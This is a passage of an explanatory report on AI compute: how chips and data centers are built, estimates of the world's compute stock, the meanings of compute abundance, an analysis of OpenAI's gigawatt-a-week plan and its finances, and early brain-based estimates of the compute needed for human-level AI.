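# Compute abundance: whether transformative AI needs it and whether compute will stop being scarce

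## What compute is and what it would mean for it to be abundant

Compute is the capacity to do the calculations that train and run artificial intelligence. The word also covers the chips, buildings and electricity that supply that capacity. Compute abundance means that this capacity is no longer a constraint. Many AI developers and forecasters believe that AI able to transform the economy needs far more computing power than exists today, which would mean the shortage has to end before such AI is possible.

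That belief combines the question of whether transformative AI requires abundant compute with the question of whether compute will ever stop being scarce. The answer to one doesn't determine the answer to the other. AI could transform the economy while companies still compete for scarce chips, or there could be a surplus of unused chips without AI transforming anything.

### From a wafer to a working data center

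An AI chip begins as a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 30 centimeters across. A factory called a fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light onto it through a patterned plate, develops the coating and etches away the material left exposed. The fab then repeats this process with other patterns and materials. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the total at hundreds of steps. The finest layers need an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. At the end, the wafer becomes a batch of small rectangular dies, and those that fail testing are discarded.

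The logic die does the arithmetic. TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all the leading logic dies, including those designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. A logic die by itself is of little use for AI because it can process numbers faster than ordinary memory can deliver them. The essay series *Transformative AI and Compute*, from about 2021, explains the problem with a simple model of a computer as logic, memory and the links between them. When the links are too slow, the logic stalls. Manufacturers therefore place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the die. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of this memory, and it is the most expensive component of the chip, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs. TSMC joins the logic and memory into one unit using an advanced packaging process called CoWoS.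 In Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, six memory stacks surround one logic die.

The packaged chip goes onto a circuit board, the board into a server and the server into a rack. One of Nvidia's rack systems holds 72 AI processors, plus the ordinary processors and networking that supply them with work. The racks go into a building with cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* records that the largest such sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years. One chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven. The whole data center typically draws about twice as much power as its chips, because servers, networking and cooling also use power.

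Output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these stages. A finished chip, for example, sits unused if there is no electricity to run it. Epoch AI judges that memory was perhaps the tightest stage in late 2025, though the bottleneck shifts over time.

### The units, and how to convert them

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on decimal numbers. FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP/s measures speed. *Transformative AI and Compute* compares the amount of work to the distance of a trip, where the travel time depends on the vehicle.

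The numbers are too large to picture, so analysts count in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can do each second, divides it by the H100's figure (1,979 trillion) and multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Other figures are given in gigawatts, which measure how much electricity a site can draw. The amount of computing a gigawatt supports depends on which chips the site uses.

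Nvidia's GB200, from its Blackwell generation, will do for a worked example. (The next generation, Rubin, had only recently begun to ship in October 2026.) Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) rates it at 2.53 H100-equivalents per processor and 2,090 watts, a figure that includes each processor's share of the server and other computing equipment. For one gigawatt, or a billion watts:

- 1,000,000,000 ÷ 2,090 ≈ 478,000 processors
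- 478,000 × 2.53 ≈ 1.21 million H100-equivalents
- 1.21 million × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s

That gigawatt of chips would do about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a day at full capacity. The same power could run 688,000 H100s, at 1,453 watts each. The newer chips do about 75% more computation with the same electricity.

The gigawatt in this calculation is IT power, which is what the computing equipment draws, excluding cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-center database adds 20% for these at the biggest cloud companies and 40% elsewhere, unless there is evidence for another figure, so a site with one gigawatt of IT power needs 1.2 to 1.4 gigawatts in total. Two announcements are therefore comparable only if they use the same measure. The same source puts the capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion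 for the building, land and utility works. Spending on chips per watt has stayed almost flat, so a given sum buys roughly the same wattage as before but much more computation.

Actual sites fall above and below the worked figure. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI, as the largest known AI data center, with 1,246 megawatts of IT power and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, or 1.18 million per gigawatt. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves the AI company Anthropic, has about 0.79 million per gigawatt because Amazon's Trainium2 chips do less computation per watt than Blackwell. These are estimates, and where Epoch AI lacks a chip count it infers one from the power, so some of the agreement with the formula comes from that inference.

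### Training, inference and transformative AI

Training is the computation that produces a model: the developer runs a huge amount of data through a network and adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs are good. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model each time somebody uses it. Training a model takes vastly more computation than answering one question with it, and writing on AI and compute from around 2021 concentrated on the final training run. But a company trains a model once and then runs it for every user. By 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was using about half its compute for inference and the other half for research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

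The term "transformative AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, who defined it in 2016 as roughly AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In this report, AI is transformative if it changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

This definition is based on effects. It fixes no level of intelligence or quantity of compute, so two people can both accept it and still differ by many powers of ten over how much computation transformative AI would take. It also makes inference relevant. A brilliant model that runs only in one laboratory might make discoveries that change the world, and some forecasts depend on this. But if the change is supposed to come from AI doing a large share of ordinary work, someone has to run many copies for years, and the training run uses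 only the first part of the compute needed.

### How much compute there is

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Fewer were running because chips take time to install. About 16 million were running if the delay was three months, or about 12 million if it was six. The world's stock had tripled within the year.

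Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. The rate was around sixfold in 2023, when the H100 arrived just after ChatGPT. Some of the data hint at a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin. Total capacity rose 2.6-fold in a year, according to a November 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If it grows by that factor over all of 2026, cumulative sales will reach about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of December. This figure is an extrapolation, since the last full count is a year old.

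Power capacity gives another estimate of the total. The 99 data centers in Epoch AI's database have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, and in December 2026 the group estimated that they held 46% of the world's AI compute. If they hold the same share of the power, the world total is about 34 gigawatts. At roughly a million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, about 34 million would be in operation, which is consistent with 52 million sold and a delay of several months between sale and operation. This is only a rough check, because the 90% interval for the 46% runs from 30% to 79%, so the total could be anywhere from 20 to 52 gigawatts. Epoch AI also derived the share from its own sales data, so the check is not fully independent.

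H100-equivalents may also understate how much capacity has grown. They measure peak arithmetic, but much of the work of running a model also depends on memory and the links between chips. On an index that accounts for these, capacity for running AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks step by step) grew 4.6-fold in one year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Even the slower of those rates is higher than the one assumed in AI 2027, a well-known fast-takeoff scenario. Its *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's stock of compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents to 100 million by the end of 2027.

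### Scarcity, and three things people mean by abundance

Compute is still scarce. A resource is scarce when it is limited enough that one use displaces another and access depends on a price or a queue. Scarcity depends on demand as well as supply, so the size of the stock alone doesn't determine whether compute is scarce.

IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* argues that compute is scarce in just this way, citing as evidence that a flagship Nvidia chip costs three times what one did five years earlier, after inflation. This is weak evidence, because the newer chip is also far better. The price of Nvidia's flagship rose from $5,700 in 2016 to $34,000 in 2022, but Epoch AI estimates that the 2022 chip does seventeen times as much computation per dollar. The 2026 rise in the hourly rent of AI chips already in service is better evidence, because those chips hadn't changed. So is the fact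 that the heads of most major AI companies say they want to buy more chips than they can get.

The literature has no agreed definition of "compute abundance", and three meanings need to be distinguished. IAPS mentions people who call compute "an abundant global commodity", by which they mean that governments cannot hope to control it. Others mean low prices, or enough chips for a particular project.

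Compute is *sufficient* when there is enough of it for a stated purpose, such as training a certain model within a year. The purpose matters because enough compute for one may be far too little for another. Compute is *cheap* when a unit of computation costs little relative to past prices or to the value of what it produces. Compute is *uncontested* when nobody has to outbid others or wait in line for it. Every use that is worth the cost of running the chips then goes ahead, and some chips may well sit idle.

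Compute can be cheap and plentiful enough to train a model, then become scarce because the model is useful. Suppose a country has 1,000 chips, which each rent for $1 an hour, a tenth of what the same computation cost a decade ago. A laboratory needs 200 of them for three months to train a new model, so the country has five times as many as the training requires. Each copy of the trained model runs on one chip and does work worth $20 an hour to an employer. Employers want 10,000 copies, but even if every chip is used, nine in ten of those copies can't run. If the chips go to the highest bidders, the rent rises toward $20. If long contracts hold the rent at $1, the chips stay cheap but are still scarce, and employers have to wait for them.

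Suppose next that the country builds up to 12,000 chips, but electricity has meanwhile become so expensive that running a chip costs $5 an hour. Compute is then uncontested, with 2,000 chips to spare, but it isn't cheap, because it costs five times what it did at the start.

When the Chinese company DeepSeek matched the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4 in late 2024 for roughly a tenth of the training cost, demand for chips did not fall. As IAPS points out, developers who can do more with each chip train larger models and serve more users. Economists call a rise in total use after a gain in efficiency a rebound effect. No company working toward advanced AI has yet decided that it has enough chips. Prices for different models can also move in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* forecasts that, if current trends continue, access to the most capable models will become more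 expensive while everyday users shift to smaller, cheaper ones, which will soon match what the best models do today.

Transformative AI obviously needs enough compute. The dispute is over how much, and over whether it is needed to train one system or to run millions of copies. The definition of transformative AI doesn't require compute to be uncontested, since a developer with enough money can outbid everyone else. Scarcity ends only when users no longer have to compete for compute, and low prices alone won't bring that about if each fall in price makes new uses worth running. AI that can do paid work also tends to keep compute scarce, because it makes every chip worth more to whoever holds it.

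## OpenAI's plan for a gigawatt of new capacity every week

On September 23, 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published a short post called *Abundant Intelligence*. He wanted to create a factory that could produce "a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week". He wrote that reaching that rate would take years and require new methods at every stage, from chips and power to construction and robotics. He did not give a date or price for the goal, or say how much of the output would go to OpenAI.

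A gigawatt a week is 52 gigawatts a year. All the world's AI data centers probably had around 34 gigawatts of capacity in late 2026, so one year of the factory's output would more than double the total. Filled with Blackwell chips, 52 gigawatts would hold about 63 million H100-equivalents, which is more than chip companies will have sold in total by the end of 2026. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion in capital costs per gigawatt, this would cost about $2 trillion a year, or $1.4 to $1.6 trillion if Altman's gigawatts include cooling and electrical losses. Making enough chips and supplying enough power are separate problems with their own bottlenecks.

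Altman wants this much compute so that nobody has to choose between important uses of AI. He wrote that 10 gigawatts might let AI work out how to cure cancer, and that the same amount might let it work out how to tutor every student on earth. If compute is limited, "we'll have to choose which one to prioritize", which he said nobody wants to do.

### The argument, premise by premise

Altman didn't write the argument out in steps, but it seems to need these five premises, and they rely on different senses of abundance.

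1. *With enough compute, AI will do things of enormous value, such as finding a cure for cancer.* This needs sufficient compute: some fixed amount for a stated purpose.
2. *Almost everyone will want AI working on their behalf.* People can act on that wish only if they can afford it, so this needs cheap compute, or AI that uses very little.
3. *If compute stays limited, somebody will have to choose between such uses.* This is a description of scarcity.
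4. *Nobody should have to choose.* Only uncontested compute will do here, because any shortage forces a choice on someone.
5. *The industry can learn to build a gigawatt a week, and that will be enough to end the choosing.* The first half is about engineering. The second half is about demand, and it holds only if demand stops growing somewhere short of what the factory can supply.

Altman concludes that the industry should build the capacity. To justify building some more capacity, he would only have to show that it has a use worth more than it costs. He needs something on the scale of a gigawatt a week because he promises that no one will have to choose between uses of compute, and he gives no argument that demand would stop there.

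The cancer example is also odd on its own terms. If the factory existed, it would turn out 10 gigawatts in ten weeks. Society could start on cancer and then begin the tutoring less than three months later, which is hardly a tragic choice. And the two uses are different in kind. Finding a cure is a project, and the chips are free again when it ends. Tutoring is a service that occupies its chips for as long as there are students. (Altman's wording is that AI would "figure out how to provide" tutoring, which could mean a project too, but then the harder question is what it takes to provide it.)

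Altman shows no calculation behind either 10-gigawatt figure. The figure for tutoring is at least plausible. Ten gigawatts of Blackwell chips is about 12 million H100-equivalents, or one for every 125 of the world's roughly 1.5 billion students. A chip can serve many users at once, and students don't need tutoring around the clock. Nobody can make a similar estimate for a cure for cancer, because nobody knows how much of the problem is thinking and how much is waiting for trial results.

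### Cheap inputs in earlier technological revolutions

Economists who study the history of technology have an older and more careful version of the claim that a revolution needs an abundant input. Christopher Freeman and Carlota Perez argued in 1988 that each technological revolution since the eighteenth century had its own key input, such as coal, steel, oil or the microchip. The input had to be cheap and getting cheaper, its supply had to look almost unlimited for a long time ahead, and firms had to be able to use it in many products and processes. RMI's *The energy transition is a technological revolution with a deadline* still applies this test, in its case to solar and wind power, whose supply it describes as "virtually inexhaustible".

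The theory requires less than Altman asks for. The input only has to be cheap, and buyers have to *expect* plenty of it. A manufacturer who redesigns a factory around oil has to believe that more oil will be available next year at about the same price. Manufacturers could believe this even though buyers competed for oil, paid for every barrel, and some went without. So if AI follows the earlier pattern, compute can remain scarce in the economist's sense throughout the revolution.

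There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on the theory. Freeman and Perez identified their key inputs by looking back at successful revolutions, and we can't tell from successes alone whether a revolution would have failed without its input. The theory also explains how a technology spreads through an economy much better than it explains what it takes to invent one, which is half of the dispute about AI.

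Whether AI is a good candidate also depends on what counts as the input. It looked like a poor one in 2026 if the input is an hour on a chip, because the rent of existing chips rose that year. But the price of a correct answer from an AI model has fallen faster than the price of coal, steel or oil ever did.

### Gigawatts signed and gigawatts running

OpenAI had already announced Stargate in January 2025, a $500 billion plan with the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank to secure 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029. On the day of Altman's post, OpenAI (2025) and its partners added five sites, which brought the planned total to nearly 7 gigawatts. Fortune's *Sam Altman's AI empire will devour as much power as New York* (2025) compared OpenAI's plans with the electricity use of whole cities.

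Seven months later, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reported that the company had passed its 10-gigawatt goal three years early and had added more than 3 gigawatts in the previous 90 days. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) makes clear that this total counted capacity under signed contracts. It also notes that Stargate had by then become a "catchall brand" for all of OpenAI's data-center plans, which makes the original promise harder to check. Meanwhile, OpenAI had rejected an expansion of its Texas site, paused a British project because of energy costs and dropped a Norwegian one, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*.

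Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) used satellite images and company disclosures to check the seven American sites in April 2026, and found only 0.6 gigawatts in operation, all of it in Abilene, Texas. The other six sites were under construction. The seven are planned to total over 9 gigawatts, most of it due by the end of 2028. Altman's factory would produce that much in nine or ten weeks, while the Stargate sites are scheduled to take four and a half years from the first construction at Abilene.

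OpenAI also rents capacity outside these sites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026) reports the company's own total, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI shows clear compute and revenue scaling to soothe investor worries* puts it at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. The company therefore added 1.3 gigawatts in 2025, or 25 megawatts a week, which is one-fortieth of Altman's target.

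OpenAI does not seem to have disclosed a newer total, so the position in late 2026 has to come from pieces:

- In Abilene, Epoch AI expected the site to reach its full 1.2 gigawatts by the end of September.
- In Milam County, Texas, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026) recorded no computing power online in July.
- In New Mexico, builders were still at work in September, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) projects 5.1 million H100-equivalents there in late 2028.
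- In Shackelford County, Texas, the power supplier received a permit in November for 620 gas engines with 2.6 gigawatts of capacity, as Thomas (2026) reports in the Cleanview newsletter. Its first permit had covered less than half of what the campus needs.

OpenAI's revenue gives a crude estimate of its total capacity. In 2023, 2024 and 2025, its annualized revenue was close to $10 billion for each gigawatt. By August 2026 that revenue was over $40 billion, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). If the ratio held, OpenAI had roughly 4 gigawatts. The ratio may well have changed, so this estimate deserves little weight.

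In August 2026, OpenAI took a 20-year lease on a campus in Ohio. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) gives its capacity as 10 gigawatts, while *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) gives 8, possibly because the larger figure refers to the power supply and the smaller one to the data centers. The first 800 megawatts should arrive in 2028, and construction will run through 2032. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reports that both companies also wanted sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because the gigawatt projects were lagging. In November, OpenAI contracted for 457 megawatts of AMD chips over six years, according to *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026), which is less than half of what the plan would add in one week.

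OpenAI's forecast for investors is also well below Altman's target. Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B* reports that OpenAI expects to have 30 gigawatts by 2030. Getting there from 1.9 gigawatts means adding one every seven to nine weeks. Altman said that reaching a gigawatt a week would take years, so none of this refutes the plan, but no public contract or construction schedule so far comes near that rate.

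### Who pays, and who gains

Altman was open about OpenAI's commercial interest in the plan. He ended the post by calling more compute "the literal key to increasing revenue" and promising new ideas on how to finance it. OpenAI has since prepared to go public at a valuation of up to $1 trillion, according to a Reuters story in The Manila Times, *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030* (2026). Because OpenAI rents most of its compute, it also stands to gain if other companies build too much. A glut would lower the rent on its next contract, and the owners of the buildings and chips would take most of the loss.

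Critics have focused on the money. Neowin's *OpenAI CFO defends spending* summarizes their view that OpenAI cannot earn enough to justify investment on this scale. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730 billion of signed OpenAI compute contracts, mostly with Oracle and Microsoft, which is 56 times the $13 billion OpenAI took in during 2025. The comparison is a little unfair, since the contracts run for many years and the count includes some maximum amounts that OpenAI may never spend. But most of the contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms, so outsiders can't tell how firm they are.

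A second complaint is that a supplier is helping to finance its own sales. Nvidia invested an initial $10 billion in OpenAI, and *OpenAI partners with Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and more* cites a report that the money would probably return to Nvidia through chip sales or leases. Deutscher reports a similar arrangement at the Ohio campus, where Nvidia is guaranteeing the first 4.25 gigawatts and has agreed to cover up to $105 billion if OpenAI walks away and the owner has to sell at a loss. Orders backed by such a guarantee are poor evidence of how much computing OpenAI's own customers want.

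Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, replied to the critics in January 2026 with the figures above, which show that compute and revenue had both roughly tripled each year. Friar added that more compute would have meant faster adoption and more revenue, but this doesn't follow from the figures. In the same post, Friar explained that OpenAI commits capital in stages, as demand appears. If the company sizes its compute to its revenue, the two will rise together whether or not compute brings in the revenue. Anthropic's record also fits badly with the idea that revenue depends mainly on compute. According to Blockport, Anthropic reported 1.4 gigawatts and OpenAI 1.9, yet by July 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, well ahead of OpenAI's.

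The critics' case has nevertheless weakened somewhat since January. You and Bye find that the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. That growth makes the contracts already signed look less reckless, but it does little to justify adding a gigawatt every week. At $10 billion of revenue per gigawatt, each year's output from the factory would have to bring in another $520 billion of annual revenue, about five times the two companies' combined rate.

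### Friar's measure: the cost of useful work

In July 2026 Friar published a post, OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), whose title echoes Altman's but which presents a different idea of abundance. She writes that AI infrastructure "is not valuable because it is large" and judges it by the cost of a successful outcome, such as a support problem solved or a contract reviewed, including the retries, the errors and the time people spend supervising. The post gives the goal as "the right capacity, at the right time, against credible demand" and does not mention a gigawatt a week.

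A hypothetical example shows why the measure makes sense. Suppose a cheap model costs 10 cents per attempt at a task and succeeds half the time, and checking each attempt takes $2 of a person's time. A correct result takes two attempts on average, so it costs $4.20. A better model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds nine times in ten. A correct result now costs $3.33, even though the model is ten times as expensive. If the developer then cuts the cheap model's price by 80%, the cost of a correct result from that model falls only from $4.20 to $4.04, because nearly all of that cost is checking.

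Friar's own figures are prices and costs per token (a word or part of a word), which this example shows can mislead. The day before the post, OpenAI had cut the price of a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. A larger model, Terra, became 20% cheaper. OpenAI's engineers had also used its GPT-5.6 Sol model to improve the software that serves its models to customers, which reduced serving costs by 20% and, in a separate change, made token generation over 15% more efficient. Friar names the cost of a successful outcome as the right measure but doesn't report it for any kind of work.

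The 20% fall in serving costs doesn't explain Luna's 80% price cut either. Adding the other gain in full would cover a cut of only about 30%. The rest must have come from earlier savings, better chips, a thinner profit margin or a willingness to lose money for a while. Friar doesn't say which. The source matters because efficiency gains free up chips, while cutting the profit margin brings in more customers without freeing any.

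Friar's best evidence comes from a benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI used the same model, Sol, but changed how the surrounding software kept track of the model's earlier reasoning. Sol's score on the public tasks rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated a sixth as many tokens. A change like that lowers the cost of a successful outcome more than a new data center could.

Independent measurements show that a given level of AI performance is becoming much cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five benchmarks fell by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3-mini. Less than 18 months later, Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

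Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games. The decline also slows over time. The price of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year, while the price of a score that AI reached two years ago falls 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest this is because companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects other researchers' estimates, which range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. So 13-fold a year is a reasonable middle figure, but not a fixed rate.

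Since the price of computation itself has fallen far more slowly, most of the drop must come from better models, better software and competition. Nils H. Lehr objected in a comment on Roodman and Bye's post that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors may be subsidizing part of the drop. Another commenter expected the price of finished, checked work, a figure Friar left out, to fall much more slowly than the price of a benchmark score.

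### When cheaper computation raises total use

Whether AI's greater efficiency ends the chip shortage depends on the rebound effect, which is the increase in use as AI gets cheaper. Suppose customers pay $1 per task for a million tasks a day, which keep 1,000 chips busy. A better model then does each task with a tenth of the computation, and the price falls to 10 cents.

| Tasks per day after the change | Daily spending | Chips in use |
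|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $100,000 | 100 |
| 5 million | $500,000 | 500 |
| 10 million | $1 million | 1,000 |
| 30 million | $3 million | 3,000 |

If an improvement cuts the compute each task needs to a tenth and customers want five times as many tasks, half the chips fall idle. If they want ten times as many, the number of chips needed stays the same. If they want thirty times as many, the world needs three times as many chips as before, and compute becomes scarcer. The break-even point is where use grows by the same factor as the price falls.

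Epoch AI took up this question in an early 2025 essay, after the efficiency of DeepSeek's models had led many people to predict lower demand for chips. Epoch doubts the usual analogy with coal and energy, because most studies find that efficiency gains in today's energy markets don't increase use enough to raise total consumption; more efficient cars, for example, mostly just save fuel. It argues instead from the history of computing. The cost of computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006, yet spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000.

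AI has so far followed the early part of that record. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given level has fallen about threefold a year, and over the same period spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (You 2026, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). OpenAI's revenue roughly tripled in the year to August 2026, while the price of a fixed level of performance fell about 13-fold. If its customers had kept buying the same quality of answer, they would have bought about forty times as many. Many of them instead moved to better and more expensive models, which is another kind of rebound.

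These figures refute the idea that efficiency always reduces spending, but they don't prove that efficiency caused the rise, since investors might have invested heavily in AI anyway because of what the newest models could do. The older record also shows a decline after 2000 in spending on computers as a share of the economy, to about 0.6% of GDP now. The essay attributes this to saturation, since a second phone is of little use to someone who can only hold one at a time. If AI stalls at roughly the level of a good chatbot, demand for it could saturate too, and better software would then leave chips idle.

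Epoch AI expects compute to stay scarce if AI can replace human labor in general, because employers could then rationally spend about as much on compute as they now spend on wages. Wages are about 60% of GDP in the United States, a hundred times the share spent on computing hardware. The more successful AI is, the less likely it is that a fixed building program, even a gigawatt a week, will meet demand. Friar accepts this reasoning. "When the cost of useful intelligence falls, more work becomes worth doing," she writes, and on that view cheap AI will keep creating the choices that Altman hoped to eliminate.

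### AI in 2026, with compute short

The events of 2026 partly test the claim that abundance has to come first. Compute was scarce all year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that demand still exceeded supply in November, and OpenAI complained that it couldn't get enough chips. Yet the models kept improving. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene, a site that had about half a million H100-equivalents in April, or one fortieth of all those sold by the end of 2025. Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was good enough to help rewrite the software that OpenAI runs its business on. Within OpenAI, long tasks that AI agents carry out with its Codex tool now account for 99.8% of the tokens its models produce each week.

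That record is evidence against the view that the compute shortage must end before AI can become highly capable. A developer needs only enough compute for its own training and research, and it can get that by outbidding others. A defender of Altman could fairly argue that more compute would have brought the same models sooner, and the record doesn't contradict that. Total capacity had also grown 2.6-fold in a year, so compute was short only relative to demand.

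It also stops short of transformative AI. In November 2026, Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tested six models, including the top two on Epoch's capability index, on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The remaining progress may still need vastly more compute.

Whether wide use of AI requires abundant compute is harder to judge. By Friar's count, OpenAI's models reach more than a billion people and two million businesses, so scarcity hasn't kept AI from spreading. But most people use a chatbot for a few minutes at a time, and doing a large share of the world's work would mean running AI all day. If one full-time AI worker needed one H100-equivalent, the roughly 34 million in operation could support a number of AI workers equal to about 1% of the world's workforce. If each chip could run a hundred at once, there would be nearly one for every human worker.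 Which of these is closer depends on how much computation a day's work takes, and software can change that faster than builders can add capacity.

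## Estimates of the compute needed to match the human brain

Altman did not calculate how much compute his goals would take. Forecasters have tried to do so since the 1970s, and most of them start from the human brain, the only working example of general intelligence. They reason that a machine that does as much computing as a brain could think equally well, so human-level AI will arrive once somebody can afford such a machine. The best-known forecasts of this kind date from 1976 to 2023, so we can now check some of their assumptions.

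### Moravec and the retina

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), Hans Moravec, then at Stanford's AI laboratory, estimated that the computers used in AI research were about a million times less powerful than a human brain. He compared the laboratory's PDP-10 mainframe with a brain that he assumed had 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off a thousand times a second. He likened AI researchers to aircraft designers who lack a decent engine and so have to get every detail of the wing right. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote, and he expected a million dollars to buy enough power within ten years.

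John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and a founder of AI, was unconvinced. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), a file under his initials, he objected that even a billion times more power might not be enough with the ideas of the day, while existing computers might be enough if programmed well enough. But he also allowed that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's million-fold increase, which is a weaker claim than that AI is impossible without it.

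Moravec later found a better way to do the calculation. Biologists know roughly what the retina does, and robot vision programs do something similar, so Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used it to convert nerve tissue into computing power:

- A retina detects edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
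- A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

The last step, scaling from the retina to the whole brain, is the weakest. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec explains that in the 1980s he scaled by the number of neurons and got 10¹³, then switched to volume because neurons tend to be larger in the brain than in the retina. The 1998 paper puts 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain. Scaling by those counts would give only 10¹², a hundredth of the 1998 estimate.

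Moravec also used compute to explain why AI had been disappointing. Computers became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs kept running at about 1 MIPS, which he rated as barely insect power. The pioneers of the 1950s had the largest machines of their day. Then funding shrank, the number of research groups grew, and each group bought cheaper machines that were no faster, going from a $100,000 Vax in the early 1980s to a $10,000 workstation a few years later and a $1,000 personal computer by 1990. The power available to a typical AI program rose only after that, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read text and recognize speech.

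Chess was the exception, because computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity. Over forty years, chess programs came to explore ten million times as many move sequences and went from playing terribly to beating the world champion. This is decent evidence that weak hardware held back the rest of the field, though chess's fixed rules and clear winner would have made it easier on any machine.

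Moravec didn't think sufficient compute would bring human-level AI by itself. He estimated that the best supercomputers would surpass the brain by about 2008, but he thought nobody would devote a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to producing one artificial person when real people cost less. He expected human-level AI to arrive once a machine that powerful cost $1,000, which he predicted would happen before 2030. This reasoning overlooks a point he makes in the same paper, that a program trained once on a large computer can be copied to any number of small ones. A developer who can sell millions of copies doesn't have to weigh the cost of the computer against one person's wages. AI companies now spend billions of dollars on compute every quarter.

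### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec estimated the compute needed to run a mind. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020; TAI stands for transformative AI), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, also estimated the much larger amount needed to train one. Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a single model that would be transformative once copies of it were widely used.

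Cotra first estimated the compute needed to run the model. She took 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and multiplied it by ten, reasoning that engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than nature's. That gives 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which a model processes as much information as a person does in one second. If such a model resembled the neural networks of 2020, it would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

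The cost of training is then a product of three things:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples

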